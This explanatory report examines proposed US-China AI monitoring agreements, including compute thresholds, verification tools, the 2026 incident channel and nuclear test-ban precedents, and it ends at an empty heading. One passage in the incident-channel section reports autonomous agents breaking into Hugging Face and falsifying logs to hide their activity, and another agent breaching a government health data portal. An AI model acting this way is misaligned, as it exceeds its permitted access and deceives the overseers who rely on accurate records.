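# Early monitoring agreements as a foundation for verifying limits on AI development

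## What monitoring agreements are and what exists now

Under a monitoring agreement on artificial intelligence (AI), countries regularly give each other information about their AI development, without necessarily restricting it. As of December 2026, no two countries have such an agreement. Researchers discuss the idea mainly for the United States and China, whose companies build the most capable AI models, and usually as preparation for a possible agreement to slow or cap AI development. If they reached one, each government would want to know whether the other was complying, and neither could quickly build the means of finding out.

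### Monitoring, verification and limits

In this field, a limit is an agreed restriction on AI development, such as a pause or a cap on the size of training runs. Verification means gathering and judging evidence on whether a party is keeping an agreement. People often use both terms, and "monitoring", loosely.

Suppose the United States and China agree to report every large training run (the computation that produces a new AI model) to each other, including its date, site and amount of computing. The agreement sets up monitoring but doesn't limit how much either country trains. If China reports four runs in a year and the United States reports thirty, both have kept the agreement.

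Suppose American analysts compare China's four reports with satellite images and find a data centre that used a great deal of power all spring but appears in none of the reports. They are verifying compliance with the duty to report, even though no limit on AI development exists. China was free to carry out any training run there, so its breach, if there was one, was failing to report it.

Finally, suppose the two countries cap the size of runs. The reports can keep the same form, but a government that reports an oversized run is now admitting a violation. A government that wants to cheat therefore has a much stronger motive to omit a run or understate its size than it had when every run was legal. Verification that was good enough for the reporting agreement may not be good enough for the cap.

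Governments can also agree on a limit without any monitoring. In November 2026, the two presidents came close to such an agreement on the military use of AI.

### Chips, power and thresholds

Proposals for monitoring mostly start from compute, the computing power that developers use to build or run AI. Anyone can copy data or an algorithm onto a disk, but compute comes from specialised chips that sit in buildings and draw electricity, so outsiders have something to look for.

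AI developers use chips for training and inference. Training builds or improves a model by processing huge amounts of data and repeatedly adjusting the model's internal numbers to improve its output. Inference runs the finished model, for instance to answer a user's question. The unit for both is the operation (FLOP), a single arithmetic step such as one multiplication. Analysts give the size of a training run as its total number of operations, for example 10^26 (a 1 followed by 26 zeros).

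By a rough calculation, a training run of 10^26 operations would take 32,000 Nvidia H100 chips three months. The H100, a chip from 2022, can perform about 10^15 operations per second at the precision developers commonly use for training, and analysts count other chips in H100-equivalents. Chips spend part of a real run waiting for data, so this estimate assumes they reach 40% of their top speed. At that speed the run takes about 2.9 million chip-days, which would keep 1,000 H100s busy for almost eight years. Each chip, with its share of the server and cooling, needs roughly 1.4 kilowatts, so the 32,000-chip cluster draws about 45 megawatts, as much as some 37,000 average American homes.

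In each step of training, every chip processes its own share of the data, and all the chips must combine their results before the next step can begin. This happens many thousands of times, and one slow connection delays all the chips. Developers therefore put the chips for a large run on one site, or on a few sites with very fast links between them. For inference, a small group of chips can answer a request alone, so a company can spread the work over many ordinary data centres. The line between training and inference has blurred, because in some recent training methods a model produces large numbers of trial answers, which is itself inference.

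A threshold in operations is the number of operations above which a rule applies to a training run. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model carries "systemic risk" above 10^25 operations, and California's 2025 law on frontier AI (the most advanced models) starts at 10^26. For the two countries, the threshold determines which runs go into the reports. An inspector who knows the number of chips, their speed and how long they ran can calculate the total and check it against the reported figure. But the total is a poor guide to what the model can do. Developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from fewer operations, so if nobody updates the threshold, the models it misses will become more capable each year.

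### The "Pacing the Frontier" statement

In "Pacing the Frontier", a statement published on 28 July 2026, more than 1,200 people at AI companies asked for the mechanisms that a limit on AI development would need. The signers included Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao and Anca Dragan, who heads AI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind, according to Nolan (2026) in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. Willison (2026) reported that by 2 August there were 1,324 signers, including Ilya Sutskever of Safe Superintelligence.

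The signers were a small share of the workforce, and the share varied by company. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, reprinted a tally from the evening of publication that compared signatures with LinkedIn headcounts. It counted 546 signers at Anthropic (9.8% of staff), 350 at OpenAI (3.3%) and 199 at Google and DeepMind together (1.9%). Senior people signed at a much higher rate. SpaceX, which owns the developer xAI, was missing.

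The signers argue that the leading companies think they may be close to automating AI research, and that progress could then outpace anyone's ability to understand or control the results. They say society may need the option to slow down, but competition deters any single company or country from doing so alone, and the tools for doing so together do not exist. They therefore asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for deliberately pacing automated AI development.

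The signatories did not ask anyone to slow down now. They proposed no threshold, did not name China, and did not specify the tools. They mentioned monitoring only in reference to existing work on tracking new model releases. This vagueness helped the statement gather signatures, since people who disagree about when, or whether, a slowdown would be right could all sign it. Some readers thought the added support did not justify the vagueness. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which regards advanced AI as a threat to human survival, objected that the wording played down the danger.

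Several signers were more specific in their personal comments. Dean Ball of OpenAI thought the United States and China would be enough to begin with, and that countries under their influence could follow. His colleague Jason Wolfe first wanted stronger domestic transparency about training and the internal use of new models, then verifiable coordination between countries.

OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the statement. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told reporters that the company had helped shape its language and that he had talked to White House officials about the need to pace AI (Axios, *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, 2026). This is good evidence that industry leaders want the option of a coordinated slowdown, but not that either government does.

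### The incident channel and the dialogue

After President Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, the Chinese foreign ministry confirmed that the two countries would hold a formal dialogue on governing AI, South China Morning Post (2026) reported. On 20 September, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed to Vice Premier He Lifeng that each side alert the other to AI incidents serious enough to count as national security events. Bessent spoke of moving "from opaque to more transparency" but presented the proposal as a communication channel, not a treaty, according to *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026). The US kept export controls on AI chips out of the talks, although they are the issue Beijing has pressed hardest to reopen.

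Less than a week later, during Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington, the two leaders agreed on a bilateral channel for AI incidents and a dialogue on the technology's risks and benefits. The White House called the dialogue the "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's name for AI in general, not only for systems that outperform people. The Chinese foreign ministry said it respected the American wording, Mint reported, but it kept writing "AI". The two governments can hold a dialogue while using different terms, but the drafters of a treaty would have to settle the difference.

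American officials also immediately said what they would not accept. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, wrote that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". According to CBS News's *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, Trump told reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes" and said of sharing with China, "I'm not looking to open it up". The second remark is harder to reconcile with monitoring, because a president can refuse every limit and still accept monitoring, but monitoring requires giving the other side some access.

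Bessent was warmer in a speech on 10 November, saying he expected the two sides to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). China's public summary of the September agreement did not list this topic, as EconoTimes noted in *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

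The Taiwanese outlet UDN, in *中美人工智慧對話 登場* ("China–US AI dialogue begins"), counted the September talks between He and Bessent as the first round and gave 27 November as the date of the next. It said officials were preparing that round within the two countries' trade consultations, so economic officials, rather than the military or intelligence services, have been running the process. Neither government appears to have published an outcome by 5 December.

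Neither government has published a definition of an incident, named the people who would staff the channel or said what should follow an alert. The investor Stephen Wu, quoted in The Straits Times article *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, asked whether a stolen model, an AI-enabled intrusion or a market crash would count as an incident.

During a safety exercise in 2026, nearly 700 autonomous agents (programs that carry out tasks by themselves) running on OpenAI's models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face and falsified logs to try to hide their activity. Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal. VOA asked several specialists about such cases in *US, China plan AI incident channel*. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, thought unauthorised access by an agent was a likely trigger for an alert. But each government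 would need a domestic system requiring its companies to report serious incidents before the two could agree on a threshold for telling each other. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the two governments to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.

*Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), had already proposed a fuller design with four functions: shared definitions of AI risks and incidents, routine information sharing, notification procedures, and consultation and review after an incident. The September agreement covers notification in outline, and the dialogue might grow to include shared definitions and routine information sharing.

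Even a well-designed incident channel would not amount to monitoring, because a government uses it after something has gone wrong and can choose not to use it. Regular reports also arrive in months when nothing has gone wrong, and only a steady series of them lets the other side notice when one is missing.

### The Shenzhen understanding on military decisions

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent told CNBC that the two had agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", as The Straits Times reported in *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. The understanding goes further than one from November 2024, when Xi and President Biden agreed that people must keep control over the use of nuclear weapons.

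Its standing is uncertain. Neither government put it in a written statement after the talks, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. In the official Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi urged both countries to guard against AI's safety risks and keep the technology under human control. The account does not mention military operations. The Czech site Centrum.cz, in *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* ("An algorithm must not decide on life and death"), asked whether human involvement means one approval for a whole operation or a commander's confirmation of every strike.

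Neither side has explained how the rule would work, and compliance would be harder to check than compliance with a cap on training. A large training run leaves traces in chips and electricity use. Satellites can't show whether an officer considered a machine's recommendation or approved it without thought, and armies are unlikely to let rivals watch their command posts.

Direct contact between the two militaries has grown, but written agreements have also been slow. A memorandum on preventing accidents, which Beijing announced after the September visit, was still unfinished in November, according to The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026). Trump and Xi are due to meet for the fourth time this year at the G20 summit in Miami in December.

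### From these arrangements to a verified limit

The two governments have announced nothing that obliges either of them to make a declaration, a formal statement of its chips, sites, training runs or models that the other side could check. Neither has accepted inspectors or any other means of checking compliance. VOA reported that Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a former National Security Council official, said the September results may already be close to the most the relationship can bear. A limit that either side could trust is a long way off, and the work toward it falls into a rough order.

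The two governments would have to decide whether to begin monitoring before they agree on any limit. Specialists disagree about whether they should, and the nearest precedent is the hotlines and notification centres of nuclear arms control. The governments would then choose what each must show the other and find a way to count chips, including undeclared ones. Because a chip's location doesn't reveal its use, they would also have to check what the chips are doing, as well as measure how capable the models are and how fast AI research is moving. They would need inspectors who could do this work without taking the inspected country's secrets. All of this would have to be in place before the two countries could set a limit and detect a breach in time to respond.

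## Whether to monitor before agreeing on limits

The case for starting with monitoring rests on four premises:

1. A verified limit needs baseline data, tested instruments and trained inspectors, and these take longer to build than a crisis allows.
2. Governments will accept sharing information sooner than they will accept restraint.
3. Most of what they build for monitoring will still serve them under a limit.
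4. Monitoring does not itself make matters worse.

If monitoring tools were quick to build, governments could wait to build them until they wanted a limit. If sharing information were as hard to accept as restraint, governments might as well negotiate the restraint. And if the tools could not be reused to verify limits, governments would have to start again. There is fairly good evidence that the tools take time to build, but much less on what governments would accept.

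### How long the tools take to build

In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) asked which tools governments could use straight away if they suddenly wanted a limit, and which need work in advance. Harack, Trager and colleagues made similar estimates in *Verification for International AI Governance*, using deliberately pessimistic assumptions, such as that developers will learn to spread training over many small data centres with little loss.

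| Tool | Scher and Thiergart | Harack and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Inspectors who visit sites | At once, given access | Comparatively quick |
| Devices added outside the AI chip | 1–3 years | As little as several months |
| New AI chips with security built in | 2–5 years, including replacement of older chips | Several years |
| A data centre that both sides trust | Possibly years of joint work | Unclear whether it is possible, or how soon |

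The estimates differ most on add-on devices, largely because the two groups have different devices in mind. Scher and Thiergart describe a secure processor that sits beside the AI chip in a tamper-resistant enclosure. Harack and colleagues would put simpler devices elsewhere in the data centre, such as in the network equipment. Older chip factories could make these, and the two countries could produce them together so that each would know what was inside. Both groups expect new AI chips to take years, and both are unsure about the shared data centre, where software would test one country's computing work without letting the other government see the data.

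Scher and Thiergart list other slow tasks. Chips that can run a finished model but can't practically train a new one would need at least two years of development before mass production, and may be impossible to make. Protecting model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from the most capable intelligence services could take many years. Scher and Thiergart also want governments to start tracking existing chips early, and each chip that a dealer resells without a record adds to the work.

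For a whole system, Harack and colleagues think a "crash program" could make a few key data centres verifiable in about one year, and that covering more of each country's computing would take one to three years of intense effort. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, gives a similar figure in Plan A, its July 2026 scenario in which the United States and China jointly regulate AI and audit each other's data centres. Preparing the monitoring technology would take one to two years, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), a summary by the blogger Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the scenario. The project also thinks the two countries could trace 98.5% of existing chips.

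All of these figures assume that someone starts the work in earnest. Friedman points out in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that the AI Futures Project's own assessment lists core work on physical inspection, reliable reporting and large-scale monitoring as not started or not on track. The Institute for Progress, a think tank in Washington, estimates that barely 50 people worldwide work on technical verification, and calls that count optimistic. The earlier figures are also not fully independent, because Scher also co-authored the Harack report, and nobody has yet built a complete system that could confirm them.

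Whether one to three years is too slow depends on when a crisis comes. Sam Altman has said that OpenAI aims to have a "true automated researcher" by March 2028, which is a target rather than a forecast. If a crash programme began in December 2026, it would have a few key sites ready about three months before that date. Wider coverage would arrive between the end of 2027 and the end of 2029, and new secure chips between the end of 2028 and the end of 2031. The Institute for Progress also cites a simple model by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, in which AI can do more than 99% of AI research tasks by 2032. On that schedule, governments could finish nearly everything in the table first. AI programming may speed up the software work, but it will do less to speed up manufacturing, installation and the mutual checking of equipment.

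Engineering accounts for only part of the lead time. Recording a year of ordinary training activity takes a year, and inspectors can practise only at sites that a host has opened. Governments are also slow. *Anticipatory Arms Control for the AI Age* (Shaw, Herzog and Potter, 2026) argues that AI companies can now alter global security faster than governments can design rules.

The long lead times apply to selective limits, which forbid some AI work and allow the rest. According to the Institute for Progress, a reliable deal today would probably need large-scale inspections or data centre closures, so an attempt to pace AI development could end up as a pause. Governments willing to accept a pause would need much less preparation.

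### Whether governments would share information first

*Proving the Negative* (Daley 2026) sets out the conditions under which two rivals would agree only to warn each other. In its test case, the United States and China must each declare in advance any training run above a set number of operations, and neither may carry out such a run without monitoring. National law requires AI companies, cloud providers and operators of large clusters to keep records that show any tampering. A joint secretariat compares these records with chip inventories. If it finds a discrepancy, it can request managed access, which is a visit under rules that protect unrelated secrets.

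Neither country gives up any training run under this bargain. Each gains time because it learns of a rival's large run before the run starts, instead of discovering the result from a finished model and having to respond in an emergency. Daley thinks the exchange appeals to both sides if they expect AI development to continue, if an emergency response would harm them more than losing secrecy, and if neither expects a small, temporary lead to become a lasting monopoly.

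A leading government that expects a lasting monopoly has good reason to refuse early monitoring. Its most valuable asset is a head start of a few months, and its rival would learn from a declaration exactly when to speed up. The rival may welcome declarations for the same reason.

This condition is stricter than it sounds. Suppose a government values reciprocal warning at 10 units and a permanent lead at 1,000, and thinks that declaring its runs would halve its chance of securing that lead. If it puts the chance at 1% without declaring, its expected loss from declaring is 5 units, so it should sign. At 2% it breaks even, and at 10% the expected loss is 50 units. The numbers are invented, but they show that a leader can rationally refuse without being confident of winning.

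The United States is more likely than China to refuse. The Institute for Progress estimates that American AI models lead by about eight months. Alexander reports that the AI Futures Project expects China to accept joint regulation partly because an enforced tie benefits the country that is behind. Trump's reluctance in September to share with China is consistent with this explanation, though it could equally reflect a fear of spying.

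Recent diplomacy gives the premise some support, since in September the two governments accepted an incident channel while Trump ruled out slowing down. But the Shenzhen understanding of November is evidence against it, because it sets a restraint without any means of checking compliance. Daley describes a similar choice in 1963, when the United States and the Soviet Union banned most nuclear tests but left out underground ones, which would have required intrusive inspection. Governments seem willing to accept restraints that require small sacrifices before they accept access. A cap on frontier training would require a large one, so information sharing will probably come sooner, provided the information is limited.

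Plan A would go well beyond limited information by letting anyone see what any AI researcher can see, including training code, and run the same experiments. In Planned Obsolescence's *total research transparency would be nice*, a METR researcher writes that outsiders would then not have to guess in advance which facts matter and could check directly whether a company was keeping a rule. The researcher concedes that the United States would have to give up much of its lead and that its companies would lose extremely valuable secrets.

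The same post describes how little companies disclose to an evaluator they have chosen to work with. METR had to tie each question to the risk of misaligned AI, meaning AI that pursues goals its developers did not intend. It could not ask a company to describe its training process in detail. Lawyers and communications staff reviewed the answers, and the companies could redact whatever they liked. For months, only a small group inside METR could discuss the material. A foreign rival should expect to learn less, so a first agreement would have to rely on basic facts such as the date, place and size of each training run.

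### What carries over to a limit

Harack and colleagues judge that governments could not verify rules on data-centre computing today but probably could after five years of serious effort. In one of their designs, devices in the network would turn the data passing through them into cryptographic commitments, short codes that can be checked against the data but do not reveal it. The data's owner could later bring the original into a shared data centre, where software would confirm that it matched the code and then test it against a rule. Because the devices record the work without testing it against a particular rule, governments could install them for reporting and choose the limit later.

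Coverage is a weak point of early monitoring. Scher and Thiergart consider a training run that needs 100,000 H100s, which a country could split among 20 data centres with 5,000 chips each. They argue that if this made the run 30% more expensive, a state determined to cheat could easily afford it. While large runs are legal, countries have little reason to split them, so covering only the biggest sites will work reasonably well. A cap would give them a reason to, and monitors would then lack baseline data for the smaller sites they needed to watch. Governments that expect to adopt a cap should therefore include smaller sites from the beginning, even though they add work and seem unimportant at the time.

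Timing also matters more under a limit. Daley notes that a warning comes too late if a forbidden run is detected only after the developer has trained and copied the model. Even his reciprocal bargain needs evidence during the run, and a limit also needs a fast procedure for challenging suspicious activity. Most of this would still have to be built if monitoring began with annual reports.

Governments may also end up limiting something other than the size of training runs. The Institute for Progress wants thresholds for the riskiest kinds of automated AI research, and incentives for companies that cross a threshold to move staff and computing away from that research. Inspectors could learn little from a log of training runs about whether a company had done so. Daley regards the size of runs as a temporary indicator, since a finished model can gain new abilities when it uses more computing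 on each answer.

Political support carries over least from a monitoring agreement to an agreement on limits. Friedman argues that verification doesn't give either government a reason to keep accepting an agreement as technology, leaders and relative power change. Both sides would still have to trust the opening declarations, the inspectors and the body that settles disputes. Daley agrees that verification cannot create an interest in restraint where none exists. Monitoring could make a limit possible if governments want one, but it gives them only indirect reasons to want one.

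### Whether monitoring could make matters worse

The main danger of monitoring is spying, and Daley shows how fear of it could reinforce itself. A country worried about what its rival might learn hands over less data, which leaves the rival less sure that the country is complying. Better analysis can make up for some of the missing data, but it also lets the rival infer more from what it receives, such as how often a laboratory runs experiments or how reliable its chips are. The inspected country then assumes the worst about what its rival can infer and restricts access further, while the rival asks for more. Domestic opponents of the agreement point to the remaining doubt and demand a higher standard of proof. Better monitoring technology can therefore reduce the number of agreements that both sides would sign.

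Daley's remedies would slow this process but not stop it. He wants the parties to test how much each instrument reveals before using it, and to keep evidence of what they did with the data. Joint tests of possible ways to cheat would produce published ranges of uncertainty, so critics could not restart the same technical argument whenever a deal was close.

Accurate information could also alarm a government. If China learned from the reports that the United States was doing far more large runs, it might speed up its own work. But China would probably already know roughly where it stood from satellite images and published models, and a reliable figure might even correct an exaggerated estimate. There is no experience with AI that shows which effect is more likely.

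Monitoring can also give false comfort, especially if the reporting threshold stays fixed. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that the operations needed for a given ability fall by a factor of about three each year, and the Institute for Progress gives a factor of at least ten. After two years, a model that once needed 10^26 operations would need about 10^25 at the slower rate and 10^24 at the faster one. A country could develop that model without declaring it and still have a record that looked perfect. The parties can reduce this danger by revising the threshold every year and stating in each report how large an undeclared run the system could have missed. Without monitoring, governments would rely on intelligence alone, which also has gaps, though the public rarely hears about them.

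The objection that monitoring delays real limits is stronger. Officials may find it easier to improve the reports than to negotiate a cap. Opponents may insist that governments first rule out every conceivable form of cheating, and a monitoring programme would help them identify more. To reduce these risks, the parties could agree early on how large an undeclared training run they must be able to detect, how reliably and how quickly, before anyone knows which side the answer will favour. They could also state that either government may propose a limit before the monitoring system is finished. If danger became obvious next year, using inspectors with cameras would be better than waiting for perfect instruments.

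Others object that an agreement to report huge training runs legitimises the race to build more powerful AI. Daley's bargain accepts continued development, and a president could present the reports as proof that he had dealt with the problem. But no agreement forbids these runs now, so reporting them would not remove any protection. Negotiators can specify in the agreement that reporting a run does not imply approval of it, though this will not stop a politician from claiming credit.

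### Rival views on what should come first

MIRI wants governments to halt work towards superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, until they have good grounds to think it safe, which might take decades. If nobody can yet control such a system, every month spent preparing better monitoring tools adds to the danger. A broad halt also needs simpler tools than a selective limit, because inspectors can check that chips are switched off or arranged so that they can't train large models, instead of having to tell permitted from forbidden work on similar chips.

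Scher and Thiergart give an example of such an arrangement. Engineers would connect 128 chips closely to each other but allow very little data in or out of the group. The chips could still answer users' questions in text but would be very inefficient for a large training run. Inspectors would need physical access but not the developer's code, and the method would require only minor changes to existing technology.

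A halt is politically difficult because it needs strong political will, which Scher and Thiergart assume from the start but neither Washington nor Beijing currently shows. MIRI's own draft agreement also takes effect in stages. For a government that shares MIRI's view of the danger, monitoring makes sense while that will is missing, but making it a condition for a halt would be a serious mistake.

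Trump holds that the United States is ahead and should not slow down. The National Institute for Public Policy (NIPP), an American defence think tank, offers a theory that supports this position. It calls counting and capping AI a category error, because AI is a general-purpose capability and countries compete over its inputs (computing, chip factories, talent and energy). It treats Vice President J.D. Vance's February 2025 speech in Paris, in which he said he had come to talk about "AI opportunity" and not AI safety, as the turning point in policy. On this view, a treaty would bind the leading country and require it to trust a rival trying to catch up.

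Scher and Thiergart concede part of this. If export controls on chips and very strong protection of model weights preserved the American lead, the United States could govern frontier AI at home and might not need an international agreement, at least in the short term. But according to the Institute for Progress, AI companies currently can't stop well-resourced state-backed thieves from taking their weights. Better security would also take years, longer than an eight-month lead would last. NIPP's objection to counting and capping applies less to monitoring, because monitoring sets no caps and would inform each side about the inputs that NIPP considers decisive.

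The Institute for Progress proposes building monitoring tools now without promising to use them. A consortium of industry and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government's AI testing body, would fund prototypes, shared test equipment and a fully verifiable data centre. In one competition, teams would make mock agreements about how to use their computing clusters and win prizes for cheating undetected or for proving that another team had cheated. US intelligence agencies would improve their tracking of foreign computing.

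This plan is more practical than the others because Washington can start without Beijing's consent and the work has uses even if the feared risks never appear. It also suits people who disagree about whether to slow AI development. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, a shorter version of the think tank's report, Fist, Khan and colleagues say they are not certain that the benefits of pacing AI outweigh its downsides.

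On its own, the plan would leave the United States with instruments but no agreed record of China's chips and no inspectors who had worked at a Chinese site. The Institute for Progress also admits that involving the US government may make other countries trust the tools less, but accepts this for the sake of speed. It wants the two countries to start discussing in their AI dialogue which technologies they would accept, and this might limit the loss of trust.

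It also recommends that the United States extend its lead over China to gain time and bargaining power. This is hard to reconcile with Daley's condition. A longer lead might give Beijing more reason to make a deal, but it would also make it easier for Washington to believe the lead will last, and so harder to justify declaring anything.

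## How monitoring came before limits in nuclear arms control

When the United States and the Soviet Union first discussed a ban on nuclear tests in the 1950s, they disagreed about whether the ban or the controls to verify it should come first. The Soviet government wanted the ban first, because it thought inspections without a treaty would only help American spies. The American government wanted the controls first, because it feared that the Soviet Union, a closed society, could test in secret. Over the next four decades, the two countries tried both orders. Monitoring helped to produce some limits, but governments also adopted limits without it, and some of those worked.

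### The test-ban talks of 1958 to 1963

In July 1958, Western and Soviet-bloc scientists met in Geneva to work out how to detect secret nuclear tests. They agreed that tests in the air or the ocean were easy to detect. Deep underground tests were harder, because their only distant sign is a tremor, which earthquakes also cause. Although the scientists had data from only one contained underground explosion, an American test of 1.7 kilotons (one kiloton is the energy of 1,000 tons of TNT), they recommended a network of 160 to 170 land stations. They expected it to identify 90% of underground events equivalent to 5 kilotons or more (Richards and Zavales 1996, *Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT*).

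Five months later the American negotiators said that new tests in Nevada indicated a threshold nearer 20 kilotons. A US Air Force seismologist then told Congress that 100 to 500 earthquakes a year in the Soviet Union and China would be indistinguishable from 5-kiloton explosions. By the early 1970s it was clear that the true number was about zero.

Meanwhile the two countries had stopped testing in late 1958, without any agreed means of checking each other. The moratorium lasted almost three years. *Working with the Adversary* (2023), a study by the American research organisation CNA, lists doubts about verification among the persistent problems in the talks, along with domestic pressure to resume testing and the wish to win over public opinion. On 30 August 1961 the Soviet Union announced that it would test again, and it began within days. It had clearly been preparing for some time, while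 the United States had not even let its weapons laboratories buy cable, in case this looked like preparation to test. The Soviet government announced the breach itself, so better seismographs would not have helped. The Americans lacked warning of the preparations and were not ready to respond.

The later talks narrowed to a dispute over how many on-site inspections to allow each year. Seismographs could not always distinguish earthquakes from nuclear tests, so the Americans wanted to inspect some of the doubtful sites. In 1960 they asked for 20 inspections a year in the Soviet Union. By February 1963 they had come down to seven, while Soviet officials spoke of two or three, according to TIME's *Test Ban Chronology*. A misunderstanding made the dispute worse. In December 1962 Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev wrote to President Kennedy to accept an American "offer" of two to four inspections.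 The American negotiator said he had mentioned eight to ten, in an informal conversation without an interpreter, according to the *Summary of Print Volume VII* from the US State Department's Office of the Historian.

A rough calculation shows how much the choice between three and seven inspections mattered. By 1962 American researchers expected 10 to 15 unidentified events of significant size in the Soviet Union each year. Suppose there were 12, inspectors chose sites at random, and a visit always settled whether an event was a test. If one of the 12 was a secret test, seven inspections would have had a 58% chance of finding it, and three inspections a 25% chance. If three of the 12 were secret tests, the chance of finding at least one would have been 95% with seven inspections and 62% with three. Three inspections would therefore have been a real obstacle to a series of secret tests but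 a weak check on a single one. Seismologists could calculate these odds but could not say which were good enough. Daley, in War on the Rocks, describes both numbers as political judgements about how much uncertainty each government would accept.

On 15 July 1963 Khrushchev withdrew his offer of inspections, according to the Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note* on the Moscow talks. On 5 August the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed a treaty banning tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which came into force on 10 October. The treaty had no verification provisions, because each country could watch for such tests with its own instruments. Underground testing continued, and six countries carried out more than 1,500 underground tests over the next three decades.

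Richards and Zavales judge that by the late 1960s seismology had reached the standard the United States wanted in 1963. Earlier investment in seismology might have removed the main technical objection to a full ban. That might not have been enough to secure one, because the American envoy in Moscow thought Khrushchev mainly wanted a treaty that would isolate China, and Kennedy probably lacked the Senate votes for a full ban even if the two sides had agreed on the number of inspections.

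### Two decades of seismic trials

Sweden proposed a standing group of experts so that some work could go ahead while the Americans and Soviets disagreed, according to the EU Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Consortium (2019). The negotiating forum in Geneva, now called the Conference on Disarmament, set up the Group of Scientific Experts on 22 July 1976. *The GSE Story* (Console, 2025) is a member's account of the group's work.

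The group had to design a world network of seismic stations, the links between them and the centres that would analyse their data. It divided the data into two levels. Each station would routinely report a few figures for every signal, such as its arrival time, frequency and strength, and would send the full recording only when another country asked for it. In the early trials, in 1978, stations sent their figures by telex. Three large tests followed:

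- In 1984 the participants exchanged mainly the routine figures.
- In 1991 they added full recordings, which up to four experimental centres analysed in Canberra, Moscow, Stockholm and Arlington, Virginia.
- From January 1995 to February 2000 a prototype international centre in Arlington ran continuously, with more than 50 countries taking part.

The data came mainly from natural earthquakes, so a government could take part without revealing anything about its weapons.

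The group shaped the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996. The negotiating mandate, reproduced by the Acronym Institute, required negotiators to take the group's work into account. Ringdal (1996), the group's scientific secretary and so not a neutral judge, credited the group with making seismic monitoring the most developed of the treaty's four detection technologies. The prototype centre's software went to the treaty organisation in Vienna, where it became part of the permanent system.

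There is much less evidence that the group persuaded governments to negotiate. It had worked for well over a decade before they opened the treaty negotiations, after the Cold War had ended. Good monitoring did not settle the final dispute either. The Lowy Institute's *AI needs trust* recounts how the conference's consensus rule let a single state block the text in 1996, so Australia had to take it to the UN General Assembly. Thirty years later the treaty is still not in force, although its monitoring stations are running.

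### The 150-kiloton limit

On 3 July 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which limited underground tests to 150 kilotons. They also agreed to exchange the boundaries and geology of their test sites, the coordinates of each test and the explosive power of some tests, according to the Federation of American Scientists' history *Threshold Test Ban Treaty*. Neither country had shared data on its weapons tests before. In 1976 each announced that it would observe the limit, but neither ratified the treaty for many years.

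The geology mattered because seismic waves from the main Soviet site were stronger than those from an equal explosion in Nevada. Under formulas that seismologists published later, a legal 150-kiloton test at the Soviet site would have had a magnitude of about 6.1. An analyst who used the Nevada formula would have put it at roughly 470 kilotons, three times the limit. Because designers could not predict a bomb's yield exactly, the two governments agreed that one or two slight, unintended breaches a year would not count as violations, though either side could ask for consultations.

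The United States and the Soviet Union began talks on better verification in November 1987. The Americans wanted to use CORRTEX, a system that measures how fast the shock wave spreads through the ground close to the bomb. In December the two governments agreed to try each side's preferred methods on real explosions. Scientists from both countries measured an American test in Nevada on 17 August 1988 and a Soviet test at Semipalatinsk, in Kazakhstan, on 14 September. The White House said it hoped this Joint Verification Experiment would persuade the Soviet Union to accept the routine use of CORRTEX (Reagan Library, 1988).

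In June 1990 the two countries agreed on a new protocol that allowed CORRTEX-type measurements for tests planned above 50 kilotons and on-site inspection for those above 35 kilotons. The treaty came into force on 11 December 1990.

The Joint Verification Experiment is the best evidence among the four cases that monitoring helped to produce a binding limit. The United States had put off ratifying the treaty until verification improved, and after the experiment the negotiators wrote the kind of measurement it had tested into the protocol. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Joint Verification Experiment* says that the steps the scientists worked out together made ratification possible. But it also describes the experiment as a product of the thaw that followed Mikhail Gorbachev's rise to power in 1985. Both governments already wanted an agreement and needed a way to resolve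 a technical dispute. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025) cites the experiment as a model for rivals who want to verify AI agreements together.

The case also weakens any claim that monitoring must come before restraint. Both governments promised to respect the limit 14 years before it became law, when each had only its own seismographs to check the other.

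### The Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers

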